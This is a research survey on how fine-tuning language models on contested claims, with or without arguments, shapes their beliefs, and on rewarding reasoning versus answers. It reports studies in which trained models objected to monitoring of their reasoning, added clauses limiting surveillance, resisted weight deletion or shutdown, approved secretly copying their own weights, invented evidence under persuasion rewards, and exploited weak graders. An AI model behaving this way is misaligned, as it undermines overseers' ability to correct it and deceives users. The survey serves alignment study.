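In *Consciousness Cluster*, Chua, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1, which normally denies being conscious, to say that it is conscious and has feelings while still calling itself an AI. The 600 short question-and-answer pairs they used state this philosophical claim in about the barest form possible. In one pair, the user asks the model whether it is conscious, and it replies that it is a conscious AI system.

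The trained model expressed views that were not in those pairs. It sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down, objected to people monitoring its reasoning, and said that AIs deserve moral consideration. When a simulated user asked it to contribute to a proposal for analysing models' reasoning, it sometimes added clauses to limit the surveillance. It added these openly and remained helpful, even on tasks that it said went against its preferences. Models trained on control data, including one trained to say that it is not conscious, did not show the same broad shift.

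The strength of the new preferences is less clear. Chua and colleagues list discomfort with monitoring among the largest shifts. But in rates that Graham and colleagues reproduce from the paper, the model objected to monitoring of its written reasoning in only 2% of cases, objected to shutdown in 25%, and said it deserves moral consideration in 63%. The average over 20 such preferences was 32%. The original GPT-4.1 averaged 27% when Graham and colleagues put ten of the training pairs in its prompt, and 82% when told to pretend to be conscious.

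The training pairs contain no argument that a conscious being has interests or that shutdown would harm it. The model didn't need one, presumably because pretraining had already supplied hundreds. A developer who trains a model on only the conclusion to a familiar philosophical question is therefore never training that conclusion in isolation, since the model has already learned what people usually infer from it.

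Training on answers without arguments can also shift a model's views in ways that don't form a coherent political position. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-32B on answers to the question "What's your favorite sports team?" One copy was trained on 99 answers naming teams from the American South, and the other on 98 naming teams from coastal states. The two copies shifted in similar ways, although Terry had expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal. Both rated the right to bear arms higher than the original model had, and both supported abortion.

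Terry suggests that the models may simply have learned to voice opinions, which the original model declines to do. The follow-up answers support this. When asked why it had rated its support for gay marriage at 1 on a scale of 0 to 9, the southern model sometimes replied that marriage equality is a basic human right, and once said that it had meant to answer 9. The coastal model explained one of its abortion ratings with a sentence about taco ingredients. With only the ratings, researchers would have reported a change of political belief. The replies also suggest that the training damaged the models somewhat.

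### Documents about moral status and animal welfare

One independent researcher also applied the document method from the belief-editing studies to a contested moral claim, training Qwen3-32B on 6,903 documents about an invented report from 2027. The report concludes that certain AI systems with long-term memory are moral persons. The documents explicitly argue that personhood consists in being a continuing subject that understands and pursues its own interests, whatever the subject is made of, and that eleven of the fourteen systems assessed met the criteria for this.

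The trained model defended the claim in most tests of belief depth. On 50 questions about an AI that had stolen bitcoin from its user in protest at unpaid work, 38% of its answers sympathised with the AI, compared with almost none from the original model. In interviews about AI welfare it called itself a moral person, although the report was about future systems with long-term memory and it was not one. It also approved of secretly copying its own weights to avoid deletion. But in workplace scenarios it behaved much as before, even when the task was to delete a long-running AI's memory or to divide a scarce resource between an AI and a human, both of which the argument in the documents directly covers.

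Each scenario had only four or five runs, so small changes would have been easy to miss. The researcher suspects that the model needs a cue, such as the year 2027, before it will use the claim. The experiment didn't include a model trained on the same claim without the argument, so it can't show whether the argument helped, even where behaviour did change.

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained Llama 3.1 8B on either about 2,500 documents or a similar number of question-and-answer chats, both favourable to animals. They asked each model 26 practical questions in which animals' interests were at stake, and another model graded the answers on points such as whether they acknowledged an animal's capacity for pain. The document-trained model scored 77% and the chat-trained model 40%.

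This result does not show that reasons made the difference. The documents deliberately avoid moral argument and never tell the reader to care about animals, but they do credit concern for animals with gains in efficiency and innovation, and they cite prestigious institutions that supposedly confirmed this. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found such appeals to authority especially effective, whereas Slocum and colleagues had found that cited authorities made no difference to belief in false facts. The amount of training text also differed. In the chats, only the replies counted in the loss, and they averaged 74 tokens. In total, the models learned from 5.12 million tokens of documents and 0.19 million tokens of chat, a ratio of 27 to 1.

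The advantage also disappeared when the researchers went on to train both models on ordinary instructions that had nothing to do with animals.

| Unrelated training examples | Trained on documents | Trained on chats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The gap closed because the document-trained model's score fell and the chat-trained model's rose. It is odd that unrelated training would make the chat-trained model kinder to animals, and part of the rise may come from the test. Ordinary instruction training alone lifted a base model from 10% to between 17% and 20%, so the score measures skill at answering questions as well as compassion. The figures don't strongly support Brazilek and Tidmarsh's conclusion that training on documents holds up better under later fine-tuning, since the document-trained model lost 25 points and the chat-trained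 model lost none.

Two other studies found an advantage for conversational data. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a workshop paper from 2026, compares political beliefs stated in conversations with documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The conversations shifted the model's behaviour on a later task that tested for gender bias. The documents changed the attitudes it expressed when asked directly about their topics, but not its behaviour on later tasks. The topics and tasks differed as well as the format, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format any better than the one on animals. For plain facts, *From Style to Facts* reports that Google's Gemini 1.5 models generalized much better from questions and answers than from articles.

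Neither format is a stand-in for the presence of reasons, since a conversation can be full of arguments and an article can have none.

### The speaker's identity or the speaker's reasons

Why would answers about taxes change what a model thinks about crime? One explanation is that the model infers who is speaking. The training text is evidence about its author, and the model then answers other questions as such an author would:

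$$p(\text{new answer}) = \sum_{\text{speakers}} p(\text{speaker} \mid \text{training text})\; p(\text{new answer} \mid \text{speaker})$$

As an invented example, suppose the model initially assigns a 30% probability to the speaker being conservative, and the economics answers raise that to 80%. If conservatives favour longer prison sentences 70% of the time and everyone else does 30% of the time, the model's support for longer sentences rises from 42% to 62% without any argument about prisons.

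The other explanation is that the model learns the premises in the training text and infers what else follows from them. A model that has learned that incentives matter and that governments misjudge markets might apply both ideas to environmental rules. Developers who include reasons in the training text hope the model will generalize this way.

The two explanations lead to different predictions when an author's other views don't follow from the author's arguments. Taste in music is one such case, and the country fan's effect on the model favours the identity explanation. Immigration is another, because scepticism about government intervention is, if anything, a reason to let employers hire from anywhere. But when asked about immigrants, the right-leaning economics model answered that low-skilled immigration depresses wages and that for decades immigrants cost more in benefits than they pay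 in tax. This is closer to an American conservative's view than to a strict free-marketeer's. However, it is only one answer, and the point about benefits could come from the fiscal conservatism in the training data.

The identities also seem quite specific. Graham and colleagues found that the right-leaning economics model went along with race science when a user presented it academically, but resisted conspiracy theories. The classical-music model gave right-wing answers on some taboo subjects and moved slightly left on the environment. A contrarian professor might hold either set of views. No real fan has 99 favourite sports teams, and the teams apparently gave the model too little information to infer an identity.

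The animal welfare study provides further support. Brazilek and Tidmarsh wrote one set of documents about concern for animals in general and another saying that helpful, honest AI systems naturally develop this concern. The second set raised the scores more. It indicated what kind of speaker the model was supposed to be, much as the trained replies did in Wu and colleagues' work on first-person reactions.

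One result from Graham and colleagues counts against a simple version of this view. They also told GPT-4.1 in the prompt that it was an economist who emphasises market efficiency. This changed the model's tone a great deal, but it shifted the model's politics less coherently than a handful of the training answers did. If identifying the speaker were enough, the prompt should have worked at least as well.

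The best evidence for inference from content comes from *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026), which trained five open models on five different answers to the disputed philosophical question of what "I" refers to. One version of each model learned that it is its weights, another that it is the running process, and others that it is its model family, its goal or its preferences. The 1,200 training dialogues for each version described what would count as the end of that self, and a filter removed any statement of a preference, intention or value.

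In the tests, a maintainer proposed ending one of these things and leaving the others alone. The versions trained to identify with their weights refused to let them be deleted 45 percentage points more often than the original models did. The corresponding increase was 52 points for versions trained to identify with the running process, 27 for the family, 24 for preferences and 8 for the goal. Resistance to the other proposals mostly fell. The versions that identified with their weights also accepted being shut down 74% of the time if an identical copy would carry on the work, but only 18% if the replacement was an unrelated model.

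A general character, such as a fictional AI that wants to survive, would have resisted all of these proposals. The models instead made a fairly precise inference from what they had learned about themselves. The training text gave no reasons for any of the definitions, so a model can reason from a bare claim, although these models had to supply the premise that the end of oneself is something to resist. However, Hao and Ho tested claims about the model itself, which may affect its choices more directly than a claim about tax would.

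Graham and colleagues gave their politically trained models 160 questions about physical direction, such as which way to turn at a fork. Models trained on right-leaning data tended to choose right, clockwise and starboard, and those trained on left-leaning data left and anticlockwise. The most likely cause is an association with the words "right" and "left", a cruder mechanism than learning an economist's character or arguments, neither of which would lead to this pattern.

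Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, found neurons that affect a model's stance on many political topics and others that affect only one. Freezing the general neurons during fine-tuning reduced the spread of stance changes to other topics by 20%. Shared neurons would be expected if the model represents a partisan speaker, but they could also store a widely used premise, such as distrust of the state, so the finding does not settle which of these explains the spread.

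On balance, identity better explains the spread to distant topics, while inference from content explains the precise effects of claims about the self. If identity is the main cause of the spread, adding arguments to the training data will change how far a position spreads mainly by changing who the speaker seems to be. An argument in dry academic prose suggests a different sort of person than the same argument in a friendly assistant's voice, which would account for the difference between 28% and 2%.

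Training on persuasive text can also make a model try to persuade users on other subjects without being asked. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) reports this effect in Qwen2.5-7B after fine-tuning on harmless persuasive text. The model's rate of persuasion attempts rose from 59% to 72% on harmless opinions and from 23% to 59% on conspiracy theories, and stayed about the same on controversial claims, where it was already 78%. A developer who trains a model on columns against the minimum wage may therefore get a model that also tries to persuade users on unrelated topics.

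### Training on both sides

A developer who wants a model to know the arguments without favouring one side can train it on both. The balance can lie within each text or only across the whole data set, and the model learns something different in each case. Suppose half the training texts argue from labour costs that a higher minimum wage destroys jobs, and the other half argue from employers' wage-setting power that it doesn't. The loss is lowest when the model starts each line of argument half the time and follows it to its own conclusion. The model is then balanced on average, but takes one side in each conversation. To learn to weigh the two considerations against each other, it needs training texts that include this weighing.

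In the balanced economics set, the sample answer on tax weighs efficiency, fairness and administrative cost without favouring one. Models trained on these answers still moved somewhat to the right of the original GPT-4.1. Graham and colleagues take this to mean that balanced economics has right-leaning implications. The sample answer is consistent with that reading, since it starts with efficiency and mentions that capital generally responds to tax more than labour does, which is an argument for taxing capital lightly. But the original GPT-4.1 leaned slightly left on a benchmark built from opinion surveys, so training on exactly centrist answers would also have moved it to the right.

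The balanced model gave no extreme answers to the eight open questions. But when prompts pushed for far-right views, it scored 0.28 for extremity, the same as the right-leaning model, compared with 0.09 for the original. When one-sided data was diluted with an equal amount of neutral text, the left-leaning model kept about half of its shift and still differed from the original in all ten political and cultural categories, while the right-leaning model differed in only two.

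Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, dispensed with reasons and trained a model to match the spread of public opinion. On how much priority the US government should give to education spending, 54% of survey respondents chose "a top priority", 34% "an important, but not a top priority", 8% "a lower priority" and 4% "should not be done". Training used this loss, where P is the share of people who gave each answer and Q is the model's probability for it:

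$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{\text{answers } v} P(v)\,\log Q(v)$$

The sum is smallest when Q equals P. In one-sided training, P is 1 for a single answer, so the model's probability for that answer keeps rising towards 1. Jo trained Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, on 70% of about 1,500 questions. The average distance between the model's answers and the public's was 0.22 over the whole set before training, and 0.13 on the unseen questions afterwards. The effect also carried over to other topics, and its size depended on how closely the topics were related.

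This gives a contested claim something like an answer key, but one that records people's opinions rather than which of them is right. It suits a model that simulates a survey, but in a conversation, a user who asks once gets a single answer drawn from the distribution of opinions, so more than half of users who ask about education would be told that it is a top priority.

Training a model to argue several sides can make it sound less even-handed. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) had a small Gemma model argue 156 moral dilemmas from classic novels, taking each of five ethical theories in turn, including utilitarianism and Kant's ethics of duty. Training rewarded the quality of the arguments, whichever theory they served. The model didn't settle on any one theory, but it became more decisive. Hedged and indirect advice fell from 25.5% to 6.2% of its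 answers to everyday dilemmas. In 44% of cases, it still sided with whoever was telling the story, whichever party that was, compared with 45% before training.

### The comparison nobody has made

No published experiment appears to compare training on the same contested claims with and without arguments while keeping everything else equal, though some come close.

In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2025) trained Qwen3-4B on dilemmas that had divided human annotators, such as whether to kill a wounded enemy soldier who will soon be able to fight again. They rewarded the model for choosing what a given ethical theory recommends and for using that theory's vocabulary in its reasoning. On 50 new dilemmas, agreement scores rose from 0.21 to 0.96 for utilitarianism and from 0.21 to 0.66 for duty-based ethics. Training on virtue ethics, which the model already favoured, produced no gain. These scores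 are the best reached at any point in training, so they are slightly inflated.

An and Du didn't train a model on the choices alone. Such a model might have done just as well, because they kept only dilemmas on which the theories disagree. A long enough list of choices on these dilemmas can distinguish a utilitarian from a Kantian without explanations, so the underdetermination problem described in the previous section hardly arises.

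The nearest thing to a direct test is by Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*. They tried to reproduce the politics of particular people and parties: 18 candidates in a Swiss election, six German parties and 21 American voters. For each one they trained a separate model on that person's or party's answers to policy questions and tested it on questions held back from training. They compared three ways of training:

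- Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for reaching the right answer. The model wrote its own reasons first, and nobody showed it any or judged their content.
- Supervised fine-tuning trained the model on written arguments together with the right answers. For the Swiss and American questions, Llama 3.1 70B had written arguments for both sides.
- The third method did the supervised training first and the reinforcement learning second.

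The cells below give the scores in that order. The scores are macro-F1, which averages accuracy over the possible answers so that a model can't do well by always giving the most common one.

| Model | Swiss candidates | German parties | American voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55 / 63 / 67 | 37 / 49 / 53 | 35 / 43 / 41 |
| Qwen3 8B | 61 / 61 / 65 | 31 / 43 / 49 | 31 / 35 / 38 |
| Magistral 24B | 61 / 68 / 71 | 51 / 52 / 53 | 44 / 39 / 45 |
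| Guessing | 50 | 33 | 33 |

Training on arguments beat rewarding answers in eight of the nine cases, though twice by less than a point, and doing both was best in eight. This comparison doesn't isolate how much arguments help a model learn a political position, because the first two methods differ in much more than the arguments. Training on arguments was supervised and showed the model the required format. Rewarding answers used reinforcement learning, so the model had to find both the right answers and the format by trial and error, from only 48 questions per Swiss candidate.

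Berdoz and colleagues also trained one more baseline, which learns from preferred and rejected outputs. It scored worse than guessing in seven of the nine cases, so it can't serve as the conclusion-only arm. That arm would need supervised fine-tuning on the same people's bare "yes" or "no" answers, with the same number of passes through the data, and the swapped-argument control described in the first section. The questionnaires are public and the models are small, so this experiment would require few more resources than the one already done.

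## Rewarding the reasoning or rewarding the answer

Berdoz and colleagues trained some of their models by reinforcement learning, rewarding right answers. In a common version called GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question, a grader scores each one, and an update makes the text of the above-average answers more likely and the text of the below-average ones less likely. The model gets only a score, rather than a written rationale to imitate, so what it learns depends on what the grader scores. Outcome supervision scores the final answer, and process supervision scores each step leading to it.

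### A right answer through a wrong step

Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use every two days? A DeepMind model reached the right answer, 12, as follows:

| The model's solution | Label under outcome supervision | Label under process supervision |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 = 6 masks every day | right | right |
| "there are 2 days in a day", so 6 × 2 = 12 | right | wrong |
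| Final answer: 12 | right | wrong |

Under outcome supervision, the false statement about days gets the same credit as the correct multiplication. Under process supervision, an annotator marks the first serious mistake, and everything after it counts as wrong, including the correct 12. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) justifies this rule on the grounds that once a step is false or doesn't follow from the text before it, later steps inherit the error, so it makes little sense to judge them separately.

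The example comes from Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, who ran the first broad comparison of the two approaches. A model that learned to imitate written solutions, which they count as process supervision, got 22.3% of final answers wrong. A model that learned only from which of its own attempts ended in the right answer got 23.5% wrong. The difference was in the reasoning. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 11.4% of the first model's contained a wrong step, compared with 19.8% of the second's. (The raters often disagreed, and the second figure could be anywhere from 8% to 32% depending on whether one rater or both had to see the mistake.)

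The models in that comparison differed in more than their reward, because only the first learned from solutions written by people. A closer comparison starts both models from those solutions and then trains each against a reward model, which is a language model that scores solutions. One reward model was trained on step labels and the other on final answers. The results were similar. With the reward model trained on step labels, 3.8% of the solutions that reached the correct answer contained wrong steps, and 12.9% of the problems got wrong final answers. With the one trained on final answers, the figures were 3.4% and 12.7%. The reward model trained on final answers had mostly learned to check steps. Its predictions agreed with the step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time.

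Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In other domains, bad behaviour can raise the score. They give the example of an assistant that manipulates its users into reporting more satisfaction.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) made a stronger case for step labels in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. OpenAI's labellers judged 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to hard mathematics problems. A reward model trained on these labels then picked the best of many solutions by a GPT-4 model, and its pick had the right final answer on 78.2% of 500 test problems. On more than 200 newer exam questions, the same reward model scored 72.9%, against 63.8% for one trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also trained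 smaller ones on identical solutions and changed only the labels. The models trained on step labels did better at every amount of data. However, the researchers did no reinforcement learning, and they graded the chosen solutions by the final answer alone, so they have no figure for faulty reasoning to compare with the earlier ones.

Lightman's labellers could see the correct final answer when they labelled the steps, and Uesato's could see a complete reference solution. The evidence for process supervision in both studies therefore comes from people who already knew the correct answer.

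### What developers reward now

Rewarding the answer has become standard where a program can check it. The Chinese lab DeepSeek trained the first version of its reasoning model with rules that checked the final answer and the format. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the team used no learned reward model for reasoning tasks, either for outcomes or for steps, because such models are vulnerable to reward hacking in large training runs. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the team also objected to step rewards because steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to check for correctness. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives automatic checking as one reason reinforcement learning became central to reasoning models from 2024 on.

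Process supervision is still used, mainly in mathematics and with cheaper labels. Math-Shepherd has a model continue from a given step many times and rates the step by how often the continuations reach the right answer. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes its labels from Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a verifier that grades whole proofs and a second check of whether the faults it reports are real.

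It's hard to see how any of these would work for claims about the minimum wage. Lean can't check whether employers cut shifts when wages rise. The continuation method could only count how many continuations end in "yes", which again rewards the answer.

For questions that no program can check, developers use a model as the grader. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) already describes this split, with rules for mathematics and code and a learned reward model for things like creative writing. Since then, many have moved to rubrics. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, define a rubric as an explicit, structured set of criteria, which a grader can apply to the finished answer or to the steps. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this reward:

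$$\text{reward} = \frac{\text{weights of good features present} + \text{weights of bad features absent}}{\text{sum of all weights}}$$

A rubric for arguments about the minimum wage might give 3 points for explaining how a higher wage affects jobs, 3 for citing evidence, 2 for answering the strongest objection and 2 for not inventing sources. An honest answer that explains the effect on jobs and answers the objection but cites no study scores 7 out of 10. An answer that explains the effect on jobs, skips the objection and invents a study scores 8 if the grader believes the study, and 3 if it doesn't. So whether training teaches the model to invent studies depends on how often the grader checks them.

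Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much a model can gain from a grader's mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, using either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). At regular intervals, they had three frontier models check the criteria for which the model had newly started to earn credit. With the weak grader, the share of new medical credits that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% over training. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. In about one in six mistaken credits, the answer stated the main claim but left out a supporting element that the criterion required, such as a rationale or a qualifier. A developer who used such a grader to reward reasons would therefore sometimes reward answers that only state a conclusion.

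Even when the model was trained with the strong grader, only judges who used the rubric preferred it to the original, while judges without the rubric preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including listed points, which doesn't penalise false claims that the rubric writers didn't anticipate.

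### Rewarding "yes" on the minimum wage

Berdoz and colleagues could check answers against each voter's stated views. A developer training a model on the minimum-wage claim has only the decision to train "yes". Suppose the model writes three answers. The first gives the labour-cost argument and concludes yes. The second says that employers with wage-setting power can absorb the rise, and concludes no. The third also says that employers can absorb the rise, but concludes yes anyway.

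A reward for "yes" gives full marks to the first and third answers. The update strengthens the third answer's reasoning as much as the first's, even though the third's reasoning supports the opposite conclusion. Checking answers against a key in mathematics would filter out most such reasoning, but rewarding every "yes" filters out none of it.

This training would also stop changing the model early. Once every sampled answer says yes, they all get the same reward, so none is above average and GRPO has nothing to strengthen. The model would have learned the position with little pressure to argue for it well. This is close to conclusion-only fine-tuning, except that the model writes some reasons of its own first.

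The developer could instead leave the side open and reward whatever answer a grader model rates as correct. The reward then measures agreement with the grader, and graders have political leanings. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) tested three publicly available reward models on 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements, and all three scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. Reward models trained only on true and false factual statements did the same in 11 of 12 cases, though usually by a smaller margin. The lean depended on the topic. On taxes, both kinds of model scored the right-leaning statements higher. On the minimum wage, the regression estimates imply that the ordinary reward models clearly favoured the left-leaning side, while those trained on factual statements showed almost no preference.

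Those models are old and small, but a newer study suggests that the problem persists. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on Llama and on Gemma reward different values, even after identical training on the same preference data. A developer who picks a base model for the grader is also picking some of the grader's value biases, probably without knowing which.

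### Judging the argument step by step

Judges who disagree about a conclusion may also disagree about the steps leading to it, so rewarding the steps may be less fair than it looks, even though a good judge could credit a good argument for either side. Suppose an argument's second sentence is the premise that a large minimum-wage rise makes some of the lowest-paid work cost more than it brings in. An economist who thinks most employers face real competition for staff would mark it correct. One who thinks employers have a lot of wage-setting power would mark it wrong and, under the usual labelling rule, would also mark everything after it wrong.

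A model has the same difficulty, and its judgment of the conclusion may also affect its judgment of the logic, which in people is called belief bias. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models on short deductive arguments. On average, they judged validity 10.8 percentage points more accurately when the logic matched intuition than when it conflicted. Llama 3.3 70B scored 85% when the two matched and 54% when they conflicted, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost perfect in both cases.

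Strong models have mostly overcome belief bias in deductive logic, but judging a policy argument requires deciding how much support the reasons give. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) tests something closer to this. It gave models arguments for and against a policy, each classed as strong or weak by the original study, and most models did not reliably rate the strong ones higher. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) reports more encouraging results on how well models can match human rankings of arguments. But across the 12 models it compares, agreement with the best model ranged from weak to strong, so changing the judge could change the reward considerably.

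*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) also lists "fallacy oversight" as a bias of model judges, meaning that a judge may overlook errors in the steps and attend only to whether the final result is correct. On a contested claim, a judge with this bias would grade the answer by its own opinion when it was supposed to grade the steps. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), ordinary plausible explanations shifted judges' verdicts on answers about images about as much as deliberate attempts at persuasion did.

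Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, studied AI-written arguments on 145 questions with no answer key, drawn mainly from collections of moral dilemmas. They first recorded which side each of four models took, then had the models debate in front of a judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. All four were more persuasive when they argued for the side they already favoured. However, when GPT-5 rated single arguments, it gave higher quality ratings to those for the other side and found more evidence in them. If these results hold, rewarding a model for winning debates would encourage it to argue for the side it already favours, while rewarding argument quality would encourage the opposite.

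The first result may reflect the judge's beliefs more than the debaters'. When both sides argued at the same time, Haiku picked the same side of a given question 84.5% of the time on average, across different debaters and arguments. Carro and colleagues did not measure Haiku's own views. But if Haiku shares most of the debaters' opinions, as models trained on similar data might, a debater who argues for its own view is usually also arguing for the judge's. When the debaters were told that the judge held views opposed to their own, they often chose to defend the judge's side.

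The quality ratings have a different weakness. GPT-5 judged relevance, clarity, evidence and whether the argument attacked the other side or defended its own, but not whether the premises were true or the conclusion followed from them. A grader could apply all four criteria perfectly and still give top marks to a clear, relevant argument about the minimum wage that relies on a misreported study.

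### Whether persuasiveness can stand in for soundness

An argument is sound if its premises are true and they support its conclusion. There is no answer key for checking whether an argument about the minimum wage is sound, but it is easy to measure whether it changes a judge's mind. If more persuasive arguments were generally sounder, a developer could reward persuasion without having to assess soundness directly. This might hold because bare assertion doesn't convince a sceptical judge, so a model rewarded for persuasion has to give reasons and prepare for objections.

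*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, October 2025) gives this idea some support. In its experiment, two copies of a model debated which of two answers to a question about a story was right. The debaters could read the story, but the judge couldn't. The researchers optimized the debaters' prompts rather than the model's weights. They started with 35 short prompts describing debating strategies, such as "You use logical deduction to win debates" or "You invent data". In each of 20 generations, they dropped the worse half and had a model write variations on the rest. In one condition they kept the strategies that were better at winning debates, whichever answer was true, and in the other they kept the pairs of strategies that were better at helping the judge find the true answer.

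The table shows how many percentage points lower the judge's accuracy was on new questions than on the ones used for selection. A negative number means the judge was more accurate on the new questions.

| Questions used | 7B: persuasion / truth | 32B: persuasion / truth | 72B: persuasion / truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2.3 / 11.7 | 1.5 / 3.3 | −7.1 / 2.6 |
| 5 | −2.8 / 4.7 | −1.9 / 0.0 | −2.3 / −6.0 |
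| 10 | −1.1 / 4.8 | 0.0 / 2.5 | −0.7 / 2.3 |
| 100 | −0.4 / 0.2 | −0.3 / −1.9 | −0.4 / 2.8 |

Selecting for persuasion gave the smaller drop in 10 of 12 cases, and Reedi and colleagues report that it often matched or beat selecting for truth on new questions. But the largest difference, 13.9 points, comes from selecting on three questions and testing on three others. With 100 questions, the differences are small and one favours selecting for truth. A small drop also doesn't by itself show that a method works, because a method that learned nothing would show no drop either. The two conditions differ in more than their goal, since ratings went to individual competitors in one and to cooperating pairs in the other.

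For the 7B model on ten questions, the strategies that won more debates also left the judge better informed, with a correlation of 0.89. Some of that correlation may come from deliberately inept strategies that Reedi and colleagues kept in the pool as a control, which would lose debates and inform nobody. More worryingly, in the run they show in detail, strategies based on rational argument led for most of the 20 generations, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two. The researchers advise against optimizing for persuasion alone.

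The setting was also about as favourable to the idea as possible. Every question had a true answer, both debaters had the text that settled it, and each had an opponent who could point out a lie. A model answering a user's question about the minimum wage usually has no opponent, and no text settles the matter.

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained the weights of models that argued without an opponent. The models played the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, with a fixed list of evidence, and tried to convince another model acting as a juror. The reward was essentially the rise in the juror's belief that the defendant should be convicted. With a juror who started at 10%, Qwen3-4B raised that belief by 49 points before training and 86 points after. The number of invented claims rose from about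 one per trial to more than six. This behavior carried over to selling houses and giving nutrition advice, neither of which was in the training.

Wei and colleagues found that, after allowing for the strength of each case, misrepresenting the evidence, pressing the juror to change its mind and inventing facts were among the tactics associated with the largest shifts in belief. Logical argument was also associated with larger shifts. So persuasiveness carries some information about soundness, but rewarding it reinforces both logic and fabrication, and the model learns whichever is easier to find. Training also made the models worse at recognising their own fabrications when asked about them directly, so a developer couldn't rely on the model to report them.

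The best remedy they found combined instructions about acceptable tactics, a few clean examples to imitate, and a penalty for forbidden tactics. The penalty is practical because the evidence list makes fabricated evidence easy to spot. Part of this would carry over to contested claims. Even when people disagree about the minimum wage, a grader with access to the studies could check both sides' arithmetic, whether the studies they cite exist, and whether those studies found what the model says they found. It couldn't check how much weight the studies deserve, or how many lost jobs would be too many. Rewarding only the checkable steps would therefore train the model to argue more carefully without training it to take a position. A developer who also wanted it to answer "yes" would have to reward that answer separately.

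An easy way to test what a proposed judge would reward is to write matched arguments for and against the minimum-wage claim, then plant the same flaw in each, such as a made-up study or a conclusion that doesn't follow. If the judge's score drops equally on both sides, it is responding to the argument. If the score drops only when the flawed argument is for the side the judge is biased against, training against that judge will mostly teach the model to agree with the judge.

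## Holding or revising a position under counterargument

Planting a flaw in an argument can also test how a model responds to a user who disagrees with it. Suppose a model's position is that a large rise in the minimum wage would put low-paid workers out of work. One user cites a study that doesn't exist. Another produces company accounts showing that local employers earn $20 from each hour of work they pay $12 for. A good model would keep its position in response to the fake study, but become less sure of it after reading the accounts. A model can be good at resisting bad arguments without being good at yielding to good ones, and vice versa.

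| | The model keeps its position | The model revises its position |
|---|---|---|
| Bad argument (the fake study) | Justified resistance | Gullibility |
| Good argument (the accounts) | Stubbornness | Justified revision |

Many studies report a single robustness score, the share of challenges after which the model keeps its answer. Suppose one model keeps its answer against 90% of bad arguments and 20% of good ones, while another keeps it against 55% of each. On an even mix of good and bad arguments, both score 55%, although only the first distinguishes between them. If the researchers use only bad arguments, a model that never changes its answer scores 100%.

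On a trivia question, a tester can count an argument as good if it leads to the right answer, but on a contested claim the tester has to judge the argument itself. The right response is also often a partial revision. A model that goes from 80% to 60% confidence after a decent objection has revised its view, but a score that counts only changed answers would not include this.

### Attacking a conclusion and attacking a premise

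A user can object to the conclusion directly, by saying "The next state doubled its minimum wage and employment rose," or to a reason for it, by saying "Employers here have little competition for staff, so they pay less than the work is worth." The second objection is only to the no-slack premise of the labour-cost argument and includes no claim about jobs, so it should matter most to someone whose belief depends on that premise.

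The law of total probability gives the size of the effect:

$$P(\text{job losses}) = P(\text{no slack})\,P(\text{job losses} \mid \text{no slack}) + P(\text{slack})\,P(\text{job losses} \mid \text{slack})$$

Suppose a model assigns an 80% probability to there being no slack, and puts the chance of job losses at 90% without slack and 30% with it. Its overall confidence in job losses should be 78%. If a good objection cuts the probability of no slack to 20%, that confidence should fall to 42%. Even completely refuting the premise would leave it at 30%, because there may be other reasons to expect job losses. But if the model states the premise without relying on it, and would put job losses at 78% with or without slack, its confidence will stay at 78% when the premise is refuted.

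Training on conclusions alone may not protect a model from this kind of attack. It gives a user no premise to refute, but the model has already learned many premises in pretraining. An unexplained position may also be as easy to misread as an unexplained rule.

Most tests of trained beliefs challenge the conclusion. In the debates about implanted facts, the challenger mainly pointed out contradictions in the false story. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* challenged the model only by telling it that authoritative sources disagreed with it. Such tests can show that a model keeps a claim, but not whether it does so because of the reasons it gives.

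### What rehearsed replies and explanations do to people

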